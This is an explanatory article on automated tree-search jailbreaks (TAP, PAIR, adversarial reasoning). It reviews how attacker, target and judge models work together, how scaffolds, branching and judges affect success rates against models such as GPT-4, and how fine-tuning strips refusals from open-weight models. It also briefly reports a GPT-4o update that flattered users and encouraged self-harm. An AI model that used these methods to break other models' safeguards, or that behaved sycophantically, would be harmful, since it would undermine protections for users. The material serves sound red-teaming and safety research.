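# How much reasoning ability an open-weight language model needs to run a tree-search jailbreak

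## What the question asks

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to answer a request its safety training should have made it refuse, such as one for malicious code or instructions on hurting people. People wrote most early jailbreaks by hand and shared them. By 2023, researchers were using a second language model to write a prompt, read the answer and write a better prompt. In a tree-search jailbreak, an ordinary program has this second model write several revisions of a prompt, keeps the most promising and repeats the process.

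The question is how capable the model that rewrites the prompts has to be. Almost anyone can mount the attack if a small model that anyone can download is good enough, but if it takes a model close to the best in existence, there are fewer possible attackers and fewer models they can threaten. Nobody has settled the question, partly because "how capable" and "good enough" can each mean several things.

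### Attacker, target and judge

The target is the model under attack, and the attacker is the model that writes and revises the prompts. A judge, usually a third language model, scores the target's answers. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the tree search, counts a prompt as a jailbreak only if the answer supplies the information originally requested. In the paper's example, the request is for how to cut down a stop sign, and both a refusal and a helpful answer about how to make one are failures. The paper's judge scores each answer from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counts as a jailbreak.

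The choice of judge affects the results considerably. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) compared automatic judges with the majority vote of three experts on 100 pairs of prompts and answers. GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 88% of the pairs, and Llama Guard, an open-weight safety classifier, agreed on 76%. Llama Guard missed 47% of the real jailbreaks but wrongly flagged only 7% of the harmless pairs. Chao and colleagues chose it because they preferred to undercount. An attack success rate is thus the share of requests for which a particular judge confirms a jailbreak within a particular number of tries, and rates from different judges aren't directly comparable.

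A static attack sends prompts that somebody fixed in advance. An adaptive attack changes its next prompt in the light of the last answer. Chao and colleagues ran both kinds on the same 100 harmful requests. Ten popular handwritten templates succeeded on average for 3% of the requests against GPT-4 and for 56% against Vicuna, a lightly safety-trained open-weight model. Their own adaptive method, PAIR, which follows separate chains of revisions without branching, reached 48% and 88%. (The comparison flatters PAIR somewhat, since it could send up to 90 prompts per request and the template figure is an average over single templates.)

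The distinction also matters when testing defences. When Chao and colleagues tested SmoothLLM, a defence that works from randomly altered copies of each prompt, PAIR's success on Vicuna fell from 88% to 39%. But the prompts came from attacks on the undefended model, so the attacker never saw the defended model's answers and might have done better if it had. Standard benchmarks have a similar gap. *AJAR* (2026), a paper on software for testing models with adaptive jailbreaks, points out that they standardise the harmful requests and the labels but leave out the loop of attempt and revision.

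*SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, describes the adaptive loop in general form. At each turn the attacker updates its strategy using everything it has seen and sends a new query, the target answers, and the judge gives a score. The attack succeeds if the score reaches a set threshold before the turns run out. The attacker can be a language model, a human, a fixed template or an optimisation program. The survey deals mainly with conversations in which the target has access to earlier turns. In the tree search of Mehrotra and colleagues, the target receives each prompt without any history, and only the attacker's side keeps a record of earlier attempts.

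### Why it matters that the attacker is open-weight

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and an open-weight model is one whose weights anybody can download. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) explains that users run such a model on hardware they choose, so the developer cannot watch for misuse or close an account. The developer also cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. When OpenAI found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm, it restored the previous version. It cannot do this for the downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

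The user can also remove the refusals by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a suitable set of examples. Casper and colleagues judge that enough fine-tuning will undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only aim to make removal laborious. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards. But people share altered models, and Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models already fine-tuned to disable their safeguards.

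Fine-tuning can also break the safety training of closed models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which argues against restricting open releases, cites an experiment in which researchers did this to GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service. The difference between open and closed models is therefore one of degree for refusals, but it is sharper for monitoring and recall, since a company that sells access to fine-tuning can see what its customers do with it and stop selling it.

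Someone who has an unrestricted open-weight model would presumably attack another model because the target can do something theirs cannot. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models are 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. The most important case for security is therefore one where the attacker is weaker than its target, and a study in which a strong model breaks a weak one provides little evidence about that case.

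### The attacker's share of the work

In the method of Mehrotra and colleagues, an ordinary program around the attacker model, called the scaffold, manages the tree search. It stores every prompt with its answer and score, deletes the weak branches and determines when to stop. The attacker's part in "running" the search is to propose the next prompt on one branch, given that branch's history. It never compares branches or plans the whole campaign, and it doesn't need to be told that a tree exists. This arrangement is common, and *AJAR* describes existing attack frameworks in general as having their sequence of steps mostly fixed in code.

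What remains for the model comes to four tasks.

The attacker has to reply in a fixed format so that the program can find the new prompt. Chao and colleagues require a small structured record with one field for an assessment of the last attempt and another for the next prompt. With open-weight attackers, their program writes the first characters of the reply itself and cuts the reply off at the closing bracket, because the attacker sometimes keeps writing past that point.

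After a refusal, the attacker model has to identify what failed in its last attempt and what to change. When Chao and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as an attacker, it tended to produce such an assessment even on the first turn, before there was any attempt to assess.

The attacker model has to propose something new with each revision, since repeating an earlier attempt wastes a query. When Chao and colleagues let a single chain run past 50 revisions, success dropped because the attacker got stuck repeating itself.

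The attacker model has to keep to the original request, because the easiest way to stop a target from refusing is to ask it for something harmless. Mehrotra and colleagues guard against this with a separate check, in which the judge model discards prompts that no longer ask for the same thing before they reach the target. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) describes a related failure called "attacker drift", in which the attacker gradually abandons its original objective over a long conversation. His attacker had 70 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't prevent drift, though he had trained it on single prompts and then used it in conversations of up to ten rounds.

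Each of these tasks is fairly small, and none looks like the long chains of deduction that "reasoning" usually suggests. The program can also take over part of at least two of them (the format and the check on the subject). The minimum ability the attacker needs therefore depends on how much the scaffold does. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025), by contrast, the attacker gets a system prompt but no search program, and has to plan the attack itself.

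### Three meanings of "a minimum"

S(a, t) is the success rate of an attacker of ability a against a target t, with the judge and the query budget (the most prompts the attack may send per request) held fixed. The claim that tree search needs a minimum ability can mean three things.

It can mean a **floor**, a level a₀ below which S(a, t) is close to zero for every target. This claim is easy to refute, since one weak attacker that breaks one weak target is enough. Failures against well-defended targets don't support it. Chao and colleagues' attacker succeeded 88% of the time on Vicuna, 4% on Llama-2 and 0% on Claude-2, and because the attacker was the same, the difference reflects the targets. A target with hardly any safety training may also answer a harmful request when simply asked, so an experiment on the floor needs to measure how often each target answers direct requests.

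It can mean a **relative minimum**, which is the smallest a for which S(a, t) reaches some chosen rate p against a given target. This minimum changes with the target, p and the budget. A sensible p depends on the purpose. A developer checking whether a model is safe may care about 5%, while somebody comparing attack methods may look at 50% or 90%. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) finds that success against a given target mostly follows a smooth S-shaped curve in the gap between the attacker's and the target's benchmark scores. On such a curve, each success rate has its own minimum, and for targets with comparable safety training, the minimum rises as the targets get more capable.

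It can also mean a **jump**, a level around which S(a, t) climbs steeply over a short range of a, so that attackers mostly fail just below it and mostly succeed just above it. An experimenter needs many attackers at closely spaced levels to see a jump, because with only a weak attacker and a strong one, it looks the same as a gentle slope. Formatting requirements could also produce a jump that has little to do with attacking skill. A model that cannot produce the required record scores zero however good its ideas are, and a program that accepted imperfectly formatted records would make the jump disappear.

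One of the three can exist without the others. If the success rate falls smoothly as reasoning ability decreases but never quite reaches zero, each success rate on the curve has a relative minimum, but there is no floor or jump. There could also be a floor that is of no practical interest because every model now in use is above it.

### Ability and willingness

An attacker model can fail because it cannot write a good prompt or because its safety training makes it refuse to write one. Mehrotra and colleagues therefore look for an attacker that gives meaningful replies to complicated histories and does not refuse. These requirements conflict because the most capable models have often had the most safety training. In preliminary tests by Owiredu-Ashley, GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks.

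Factors other than reasoning ability can reverse a ranking of attacker models. Chao and colleagues tried three attackers against Vicuna on the same 100 requests. Mixtral succeeded on 88%, Vicuna itself on 78%, and GPT-3.5, the largest of the three by the parameter counts they list, on 69%. They suspect two causes unrelated to reasoning: GPT-3.5 had safety training that the others lacked, and as a closed model it did not let their program start its replies in the right format. If they are right, the result does not show that a more capable model makes a worse attacker.

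Refusals by the attacker also distort an experiment's results about the target. When the attacker refuses, it sends no prompt and the turn is lost, so the target looks more resistant than it is. In Owiredu-Ashley's pilot of 15 conversations with three targets, the attacker refused three times, even though he had fine-tuned it specifically not to refuse. All three refusals came in conversations with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which could have made that model look more resistant than it was, though the pilot is far too small to rank the targets.

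Panfilov and colleagues note that earlier studies mostly used attackers with little safety training, such as Vicuna and Mixtral. They instead fine-tuned 22 open-weight models to remove their refusals before comparing them, and took benchmark scores from the altered versions in case fine-tuning had reduced their ability. Comparing models without refusals is right for open-weight attackers, since a determined user can remove the refusals too. Refusals then mean extra work for the user, but the minimum requirement concerns only ability. Closed attackers still have their refusals, so an experiment with one measures willingness and ability together.

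### Reasoning, and what the studies measure

An attacker model might succeed through reasoning, by working out step by step why the target refused. It might also succeed because it knows a lot, follows the instructions in its system prompt closely, or writes persuasively. These abilities tend to improve together from one model to the next, so it is easy to measure one and describe it as another.

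Panfilov and colleagues mainly use MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across many academic subjects, as a stand-in for attacking ability. Nearly every benchmark they try correlates with success. The social-science parts of MMLU-Pro correlate most strongly, ahead of the science and engineering parts. They speculate that good attackers draw on psychological insight and persuasiveness, but grant that the correlation does not establish a cause and that a multiple-choice test does not measure persuasion directly. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* instead credits its attackers' success to planning in a scratchpad, a private working text that the target cannot see. Both explanations may be right, since the set-ups differ so much.

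A cleaner test of reasoning would keep the attacker's weights, the scaffold, the target and the budget constant, and change only whether the attacker reasons before writing a prompt. Comparing two different models doesn't isolate reasoning, however far apart their scores are, because the models also differ in knowledge, instruction following and persuasiveness.

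## A 13-billion-parameter attacker against GPT-4: the first tree search

Mehrotra and colleagues introduced the first tree-search jailbreak, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), in December 2023. They used Vicuna-13B as the attacker throughout, an open-weight model with 13 billion parameters that was far less capable than GPT-4. With it, they found jailbreaks against GPT-4 for 90% of their harmful requests. Vicuna carried out only part of the attack, however, so this result alone does not show that a weak model is enough. Several smaller tests in the paper's appendices help to show which part Vicuna handled.

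### How the search works

Three numbers set the size of the tree. The attacker writes b revisions of each prompt (the branching factor), the program keeps at most w prompts for the next round (the width), and the search runs for at most d rounds (the depth). Mehrotra and colleagues set b = 4, w = 10 and d = 10.

The tree starts as a single node, which holds the harmful request and an empty history. Each round then has four steps.

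1. **Branch.** For every prompt still in the tree, the attacker reads the history of that branch and writes b revisions. Before each one it writes a few sentences on what to change.
2. **Discard off-topic prompts.** The judge answers yes or no to whether each new prompt still asks for the same information as the original request, and the program deletes those that fail.
3. **Query and score.** The program sends the remaining prompts to the target, and the judge scores the answers from 1 to 10. A 10 ends the search. Otherwise the program adds the result to the branch's history, where the attacker can read it in the next round.
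4. **Keep the best.** If more than w prompts remain, the program keeps the w with the highest scores and breaks ties arbitrarily.

PAIR, the single-chain method of Chao and colleagues, is the special case in which b = 1 and the program deletes nothing. Its designers recommend running many chains of three prompts each. Mehrotra and colleagues noticed that many of these chains opened in nearly the same way, and they suspect this is because the attacker begins every chain from the same empty history. In a tree, the branches soon have different histories, so the attacker works from different material.

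The settings limit how many prompts the target can receive. The first round produces 4 prompts and the second 4 × 4 = 16. The program keeps 10 of those, so each of the remaining eight rounds produces 10 × 4 = 40. A search that never succeeds and never loses a prompt to the off-topic check therefore sends

4 + 16 + 8 × 40 = 340 prompts.

(The formula in the paper's appendix counts one more round, which gives 380, under a simpler upper bound of w × b × d = 400.)

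On average, the search sent far fewer prompts than the maximum of 340. Against GPT-4 it averaged 28.8 prompts per request, including requests for which it failed. Against Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta, 96% of the searches failed and the average was 66.4 prompts, so failed searches averaged at most about 69, a fifth of the maximum. The off-topic check probably explains much of the difference, because Mehrotra and colleagues found that most of the prompts their attacker wrote were off-topic.

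### Results on the models of 2023 and 2024

The main experiment used 50 harmful requests in 32 categories, which Chao and colleagues had selected from a larger public set called AdvBench. GPT-4 judged the answers both during the search and for the final count. The experimenters cut each target's answer off at 150 tokens, or roughly a hundred words, so a success means that the target had begun to comply in detail, not that it had given complete working instructions. The requests also vary in how much harm an answer could do. *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark for comparing attacks and defences, reports that half of a sample of AdvBench requests could be answered with a Google search. The success rates therefore measure how often safety training failed, not how much dangerous information the targets revealed.

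The table shows the share of the 50 requests on which each method succeeded, first according to GPT-4 and then according to the researchers, who didn't know which method had produced each answer.

| Target | TAP, GPT-4 as judge | TAP, mean prompts | PAIR, GPT-4 as judge | PAIR, mean prompts | TAP, human judgement | PAIR, human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 98% | 11.8 | 94% | 14.7 | 84% | 82% |
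| Llama-2-7B | 4% | 66.4 | 0% | 60.0 | 4% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76% | 23.1 | 56% | 37.7 | 80% | 68% |
| GPT-4 | 90% | 28.8 | 60% | 39.6 | 74% | 60% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84% | 22.5 | 44% | 47.1 | 76% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 16.2 | 78% | 40.3 | 88% | 62% |
| PaLM 2 | 98% | 16.2 | 86% | 27.6 | 70% | 62% |
| Gemini Pro | 96% | 12.4 | 81% | 11.3 | 76% | 62% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 116.2 | 24% | 55.0 | 42% | 22% |

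Developers have since replaced all the models tested. The GPT-4 in the table is a version from June 2023, and the newest targets in Mehrotra and colleagues' 2024 conference paper, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, date from the first half of that year. By March 2025, TAP was already doing worse on some newer models. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025), which presents a rival attack system, reports that TAP succeeded for 88% of requests on the older open-weight model Mixtral and 60% on Llama-3.1-70B, but had negligible success on Claude 3.5. Those tests used different requests, so the percentages aren't directly comparable with the ones in the table. They also don't show how well TAP works against the models of 2026.

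TAP's success rate also depends on the judge. When people judge the responses instead of GPT-4, the rate falls from 90% to 74% on GPT-4 and from 98% to 70% on PaLM 2. Mehrotra and colleagues estimate that GPT-4, as a judge, wrongly accepts 13% of failures and misses no real jailbreaks. The estimate of no misses is hard to reconcile with PAIR's rate on GPT-4 Turbo, which rises from 44% to 58% with human judges, cutting TAP's lead there from 40 percentage points to 18. TAP is ahead of PAIR on all nine targets with either judge, though by only two requests on Llama-2.

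Part of TAP's lead over PAIR may come from a higher query limit. PAIR averaged 60.0 prompts on Llama-2, where it never succeeded, which suggests that its limit was 60. TAP could send several times as many. On Claude 3 Opus, TAP averaged 116.2 prompts and PAIR 55.0, so the extra prompts could explain some of the difference between TAP's 60% success rate and PAIR's 24%. On GPT-4o, the higher limit is unlikely to be the main reason, since TAP succeeded more often with fewer than half as many prompts on average.

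Mehrotra and colleagues also checked whether they had tuned TAP too closely to the 50 requests. After fixing the design, they used another language model to generate variants of the originals and kept 123 of them. On GPT-4, TAP succeeded for 89% of these, with 28.7 prompts on average, and PAIR succeeded for 60%. Because the new requests resemble the old ones, the result is better evidence against overtuning than evidence that the method works for other kinds of harm.

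In a further test, Llama Guard screened each target's answers and replaced any it classified as unsafe with a refusal. The attacker received those refusals and could adapt to them. TAP still succeeded for 84% of requests on GPT-4, 80% on GPT-4 Turbo and 44% on Claude 3 Opus. On GPT-3.5 Turbo its rate rose from 76% to 84%. A filter that only adds refusals shouldn't make a target easier to break, so the rise of four requests is presumably due to chance. It gives a rough idea of how much rates in this experiment can vary.

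### What branching and pruning add

Mehrotra and colleagues tested which parts of the search mattered by removing them one at a time, with GPT-4 Turbo as the target and the same attacker and judge. The full method succeeded for 84% of requests, using 22.5 prompts on average. Without branching, it succeeded for 48% and averaged 33.1 prompts. Without the off-topic check, it succeeded for 72% and averaged 55.4.

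Without branching, the attack succeeded on 18 fewer requests out of 50, a drop too large to put down to chance. Sending fewer prompts doesn't explain the drop either. A single chain uses far fewer prompts than a tree, so the experimenters ran it 40 times per request and counted a success if any run worked.

One likely reason for the drop has to do with how unreliable the attacker was. In the printed algorithm, a search without branching ends as soon as the judge finds its only prompt off-topic, and most of Vicuna's prompts were off-topic. Suppose, for illustration, that each prompt has a 40% chance of staying on topic, independently of the others. A single chain then gets through three rounds with probability 0.4³, or about 6%. With four revisions of each prompt, at least one stays on topic with probability 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 87%. Branching thus lets the program make up for an attacker that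 gets the task wrong more often than right, as long as it sometimes gets it right. (PAIR, which has neither branching nor deletion, managed 44% on the same target, much the same as TAP without branching.)

The off-topic check has a less certain effect on success. The difference between 84% and 72% is six requests, not many more than the four that separated two of the GPT-3.5 Turbo results above. The saving in prompts is clearer, since the search needed more than twice as many without the check. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that without it, off-topic prompts can fill all ten places at the end of a round and push out the useful ones. They also found that an off-topic prompt in the history makes the attacker more likely to wander off again, so it pays to delete such prompts early. (The average of 55.4 is itself lower than the printed algorithm implies. Fourteen failed searches of 340 prompts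 each would by themselves bring it to 95, so some of them must have ended early for another reason.)

All three versions used the same attacker weights, but success ranged from 48% to 84%, so the result depends heavily on the program around the attacker. When Panfilov and colleagues later compared several scaffolds across many pairs of attacker and target, the full program, TAP, did best overall, even with a tree of width 2 and depth 4.

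Feedback from the target also appears to have mattered. Mehrotra and colleagues took the 49 jailbreaks the search had found against Vicuna and sent them unchanged to GPT-4, where 7 worked. When the attacker could read GPT-4's own answers and revise its prompts, it succeeded for 45 of 50 requests. This comparison exaggerates the value of feedback, because Vicuna is easy to jailbreak and the search stops at the first prompt that works, however weak. Still, reusing prompts that had worked on Vicuna was far less effective than searching against GPT-4 directly.

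### GPT-4 as the judge

The most obvious reason not to call this attack weak is that GPT-4 took part in it. GPT-4 identified off-topic prompts, scored every answer and determined when the search ended. When GPT-4 was also the target, the attacking system therefore included a model as capable as the one it was attacking.

Mehrotra and colleagues tested how much this mattered by replacing the judge with three weaker ones: GPT-3.5 Turbo, a simple program that counts any answer without stock phrases of refusal as a jailbreak, and Llama Guard, a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters. The last two can't detect off-topic prompts, so the searches that used them ran without that check. In every case, GPT-4 did the final scoring after the search had ended.

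| Judge during the search | Off-topic check | Vicuna-13B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Mean prompts, GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | yes | 98% | 76% | 84% | 22.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | yes | 14% | 4% | 4% | 4.4 |
| Refusal phrases | no | 24% | 8% | 4% | 5.6 |
| Llama Guard | no | 62% | 27% | 26% | 78.7 |

The number of prompts suggests that the success rate fell from 84% to 4% because the searches stopped too early. GPT-3.5 Turbo and the phrase check kept misclassifying responses as jailbreaks, which ended the search after four to six prompts on average and gave Vicuna little chance to revise anything. Even against Vicuna itself, which gives way to almost any attack, the search with GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge succeeded for only 14% of requests. These two rows are therefore poor evidence of how much the attacker contributed.

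Llama Guard failed for a different reason. In this set-up it read only the target's answer, not the request, so it could recognise harmful text but couldn't tell whether the text was what the user had asked for. The comparison of judges by Chao and colleagues showed that it also tends to miss real jailbreaks, which would keep a search running after it had succeeded. Its 26% on GPT-4 Turbo is best compared with the 72% that GPT-4 achieved as judge without the off-topic check, so replacing the scorer alone lowered the success rate by 46 percentage points.

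The search still broke what was then OpenAI's most advanced commercially available model for 26% of the requests, using an attacker and a judge that anyone could download and that had at most 13 billion parameters each. GPT-4 was used only afterwards, to count the successes. An attack with small open-weight models alone was therefore possible in 2023, though it succeeded much less often and needed more than three times as many prompts.

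In another test in the same appendix, Mehrotra and colleagues had GPT-4, as the judge, give only two scores, success or failure, instead of a mark from 1 to 10. The attack succeeded on GPT-4 Turbo 86% of the time, with 23.4 prompts on average, practically the same as before. With two scores, the program cannot rank the prompts it keeps. Any success ends the search, so every prompt still in the tree has the same failing score, and the program picks ten of them arbitrarily. The attacker's only feedback from the score is that it failed, although it can still read the target's answer. The search evidently did not need GPT-4's fine grading to find jailbreaks. GPT-4 helped by recognising real successes and, less certainly, by removing off-topic prompts.

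Someone attacking by hand can often recognise a success without a model, by reading 20 or 30 replies and checking whether any contains the answer they want. This is harder for a person who lacks the expertise to tell correct instructions from merely plausible ones, but GPT-4 may have had the same trouble. Running hundreds of requests requires an automatic judge, which an attacker can rent. Mehrotra and colleagues put the cost at less than 3 US dollars per request with GPT-4 as the judge. Renting a judge restores one of the controls that open weights remove, because the company that runs it receives every harmful answer it has to score and can close the account.

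Small open-weight attackers are still paired with rented judges. In garak, a program that scans language models for weaknesses, the default settings for this method use the 8-billion-parameter Ministral-8B as attacker and OpenAI's GPT-5-nano as judge. These defaults don't show that an attacker of this size can break current models, but anyone who runs garak's version unchanged is testing the target against a small attacker and may conclude that the target is safer than it is. PyRIT, a toolkit for testing models with attacks, lets the user choose the attacker but defaults to a smaller tree, with b = 2, w = 3 and d = 5, which would allow at most 24 prompts under the printed algorithm.

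### What people wrote for the attacker

Vicuna's instructions also helped it. Mehrotra and colleagues reused the system prompt that Chao and colleagues had written for PAIR. It describes the task and the scoring, recommends a general three-step strategy, gives an example of a useful assessment of a failed attempt, and includes two sample attacks with an explanation of why each is effective. Because the researchers supplied the attacking ideas, Vicuna had to apply them to a particular request and vary them after a refusal, which is a smaller task than inventing an attack.

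One test used a shorter system prompt that removed some of this help. It kept the three-step strategy but dropped the examples and no longer asked the attacker to write an assessment before each new prompt. With GPT-4 Turbo as the target and GPT-4 as the judge, success fell from 84% to 82%, a difference of one request out of 50, and the average number of prompts rose from 22.5 to 35.0. The examples and the written assessment together therefore made little difference to whether the search succeeded. They may have made it faster, but since the test removed both at once, it is unclear which was responsible.

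The assessment is the only step where Vicuna reasons in words about why the last attempt failed, and the search did almost as well when Vicuna skipped it. Chao and colleagues ran a related test on PAIR, which has no tree to compensate for a poor revision. In TAP, a weaker revision may require only some extra prompts, because the attacker has three more tries at the same point and up to nine other branches.

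None of these tests removes the strategy from Vicuna's instructions, so they don't show how well it would have done if given only the goal. This limits claims about the model's ability more than claims about the threat, because the instructions are public and anyone who downloads an attacker model can copy them too.

### Whether a weak attacker is enough

The results show that an attacker doesn't have to be about as capable as its target. Vicuna-13B wrote every prompt that broke GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. GPT-4 helped as judge, but the search with Llama Guard did without that help and still succeeded for a quarter of the requests on GPT-4 Turbo. If tree search requires a minimum level of capability, Vicuna-13B is above it, at least when the attacker receives the same instructions and runs inside the same kind of program.

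The experiment shows much less about how success changes with the attacker's ability. It tested only one attacker, so it cannot show whether success rises gradually or jumps. Mehrotra and colleagues note that a better choice of attacker might improve the method, but leave this to future work. Their two baselines, PAIR and GCG, also do not include sending the request unchanged. This matters little for GPT-4, where PAIR failed on 40% of the requests, but Vicuna's near-perfect success rate against itself could partly reflect how little it takes to make Vicuna comply.

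The result for Llama-2-7B is the hardest to interpret. The model has about half as many parameters as the attacker, yet the search jailbroke it for only 2 of 50 requests. GCG, which uses the target's weights to find strings of characters that make it comply, did jailbreak it for 54% of the requests, with about 256,000 queries for each. A more capable attacker might have found prompts in ordinary language that Vicuna did not. It is equally possible that few such prompts existed, in which case a better attacker would also have failed.

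*HarmBench*, which compares 18 attack methods, including TAP, on 33 models and defences, found that a target's size was a poor guide to its resistance. Within six families of models, ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters, larger models were no harder to break than smaller ones, but the differences between families were large. *HarmBench* attributes this to developers' training data and procedures. The ability an attacker needs may therefore differ greatly between two targets of the same size, and Vicuna's success against GPT-4 doesn't imply success against a smaller target trained to refuse more firmly.

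## Taking the reasoning out, and putting more in

Mehrotra and colleagues tested only one attacker, but two other studies compared several. Chao and colleagues tried three attackers with PAIR and also tested one of them without letting it write out its reasoning. In *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time*, Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tried a weak attacker, a stronger one and a model trained specifically to reason, and they gave the search a more informative signal than a judge's verdict. Four of the five researchers on the second study had helped develop PAIR or TAP, the methods they compared theirs against.

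### PAIR without the written assessment

A PAIR attacker writes an assessment before each new prompt. This is a simple form of chain-of-thought, text in which a model works through a problem before answering. Chao and colleagues removed the instruction to write the assessment and, in a separate test, removed the attacker's human-written example prompts. The table shows both tests and the comparison of attackers. The target is always Vicuna-13B, and the last column covers only requests on which the attack succeeded.

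| Test | Attacker | Instructions | Success | Mean prompts per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Mixtral | full | 88% | 10.0 |
| Attackers | Vicuna-13B | full | 78% | 20.0 |
| Attackers | GPT-3.5 | full | 69% | 28.6 |
| Instructions | Mixtral | full | 93% | 13.0 |
| Instructions | Mixtral | no written assessment | 87% | 14.7 |
| Instructions | Mixtral | no examples | 76% | 14.0 |

Without the assessment, success fell by six percentage points and the attack needed slightly more prompts. Chao and colleagues take this as a sign that chain-of-thought improves the search. But Mixtral's success rate with full instructions was 88% in one test and 93% in the other, a difference they do not explain. If the rate can differ by five points with the same attacker, target and instructions, a six-point drop is weak evidence that chain-of-thought helps.

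The assessment also had little chance to affect the result of this test. There is nothing to assess on the first turn, so the program leaves that part of an open-weight attacker's reply blank. Chao and colleagues found that jailbreaks were most likely to come from the first or second prompt in a chain, so many successful chains contained at most one assessment. Reasoning about failures could help much more against a target that takes ten rounds to break. Mixtral still had its earlier prompts and the target's answers in context, so it may have drawn some of the same conclusions without writing them down.

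The examples made a larger difference. Without them, success fell by 17 points, and Chao and colleagues noticed that the attacker's prompts became more direct and less inventive. They had also written three versions of the attacker's instructions, each recommending a different general strategy, and the version based on role-playing was enough by itself for 82 of the 88 successes against Vicuna. Mixtral therefore seems to have gained more from ideas that people supplied than from its own account of what had gone wrong. (In TAP, which has a whole tree of further attempts to fall back on, removing both the examples and the assessment made little difference to success.)

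### Why GPT-3.5 did worst

With 100 requests per attacker, the 19-point gap between Mixtral and GPT-3.5 is too large to attribute to chance. Chance could explain the nine-point gap between Vicuna and GPT-3.5, so the experiment doesn't establish that GPT-3.5 was a worse attacker than Vicuna.

Chao and colleagues suspect that safety training and formatting trouble lowered GPT-3.5's score. Either could, but the failures would have to be frequent, because PAIR runs 30 chains of three prompts and an attacker that loses an occasional turn still has dozens left. If GPT-3.5's usable prompts were as good as Mixtral's and the program counted every turn, usable or not, roughly two-thirds of its replies would have to be unusable to raise the average from 10.0 prompts to 28.6. That rate is high but possible for a model trained to refuse such work. The one formatting fault that Chao and colleagues describe,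 an invented assessment on the first turn, would still leave a usable prompt.

GPT-3.5 may also have been worse at writing these prompts. It is the largest of the three attackers, but parameter counts are a poor guide to ability across developers, and Mixtral was newer and, according to Chao and colleagues, the best open-weight model of its time. OpenAI and other companies now offer a setting that guarantees a correctly formatted record. Repeating the test with that setting would be an easy way to rule out formatting as an explanation, though refusals would still need to be counted.

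### A numerical signal from the target

A yes-or-no judge gives the attacker very little information until a prompt succeeds, because sixteen refusals all get the same verdict. Sabbaghi and colleagues instead measured how close each prompt came to working.

A language model writes by giving every possible next piece of text, called a token, a probability. For each harmful request, the researchers fixed an opening phrase with which a compliant answer might begin, and then calculated how likely the target was to start with it. If the phrase consists of tokens y₁ to yₗ, the loss of a prompt P is

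L(P) = −log p(y₁, …, yₗ | P) = −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | P, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁).

A lower loss means the target is closer to agreeing. If one prompt gives the phrase a probability of 1 in 1,000, its loss is about 6.9. If another gives it a probability of 1 in 100, its loss is about 4.6. The target would very probably refuse both, but the program can compare the losses and choose the second prompt to build on.

The search uses this number in a tree, as TAP does, but the tree holds instructions to the attacker instead of prompts. Each round works as follows.

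1. The attacker writes 16 prompts from the most promising set of instructions so far.
2. The program calculates the loss of each prompt and sorts them from best to worst.
3. The attacker model, now in the role of critic, compares prompts from the sorted list and explains in words why the better ones are better. It does this eight times.
4. The same model, as editor, rewrites the instructions in the light of each explanation, which gives eight new versions.
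5. The program scores each version by the lowest loss among the prompts it leads to, and keeps up to 32 versions. If none of the new ones is an improvement, it goes back to an older one.

Over 15 rounds, the attack sends the target 240 prompts to answer and makes well over a thousand further calculations of the loss. When Vicuna is the attacker, it does all the writing without help from a stronger model, though the program helps a lot by doing the ranking and deciding where to search next.

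The method needs access that most attackers don't have. PAIR needs only the target's answers, and Chao and colleagues put its cost against Vicuna at about 3 US cents per jailbreak. Sabbaghi and colleagues had to run the target on their own hardware, because they needed its probabilities for a phrase they chose in order to calculate the loss. Even the company that hosted the open-weight Llama-3.1-405B for them did not provide the full set of probabilities. Somebody who has the target's weights could instead fine-tune its refusals away, so the direct form of this attack is more useful for experiments than for real attacks.

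### The same search with a weak and a stronger attacker

Sabbaghi and colleagues ran PAIR, TAP and their own method against Meta's open-weight Llama-3-8B, first with Vicuna-13B as the attacker and then with Mixtral. They used 50 requests from *HarmBench* and counted a success only if the benchmark's judge and three human experts all accepted it.

| Method | Vicuna-13B as attacker | Mixtral as attacker |
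|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 20% | 66% |
| TAP | 18% | 76% |
| Adversarial Reasoning | 64% | 88% |

With PAIR, the stronger attacker raised the number of successes from 10 requests to 33, and with TAP from 9 to 38. When Chao and colleagues made the same change against Vicuna, success rose only from 78% to 88%. The choice of attacker mattered much less against Vicuna, which almost any attacker could jailbreak, than against the harder target. This fits the idea of a relative minimum, and it limits what anyone can conclude from Vicuna's success in the first TAP experiments. TAP's usual lead over PAIR also disappeared when Vicuna was the attacker, so branching did not make up for a weak model here.

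The numerical signal made up for much of the weakness, taking Vicuna to 64%, almost level with PAIR using Mixtral. Evidently Vicuna could write prompts that broke Llama-3-8B for most of the requests, but lacked a way to find them in PAIR and TAP. Mixtral still did better than Vicuna with the signal, but the gap shrank from 46 points under PAIR to 24.

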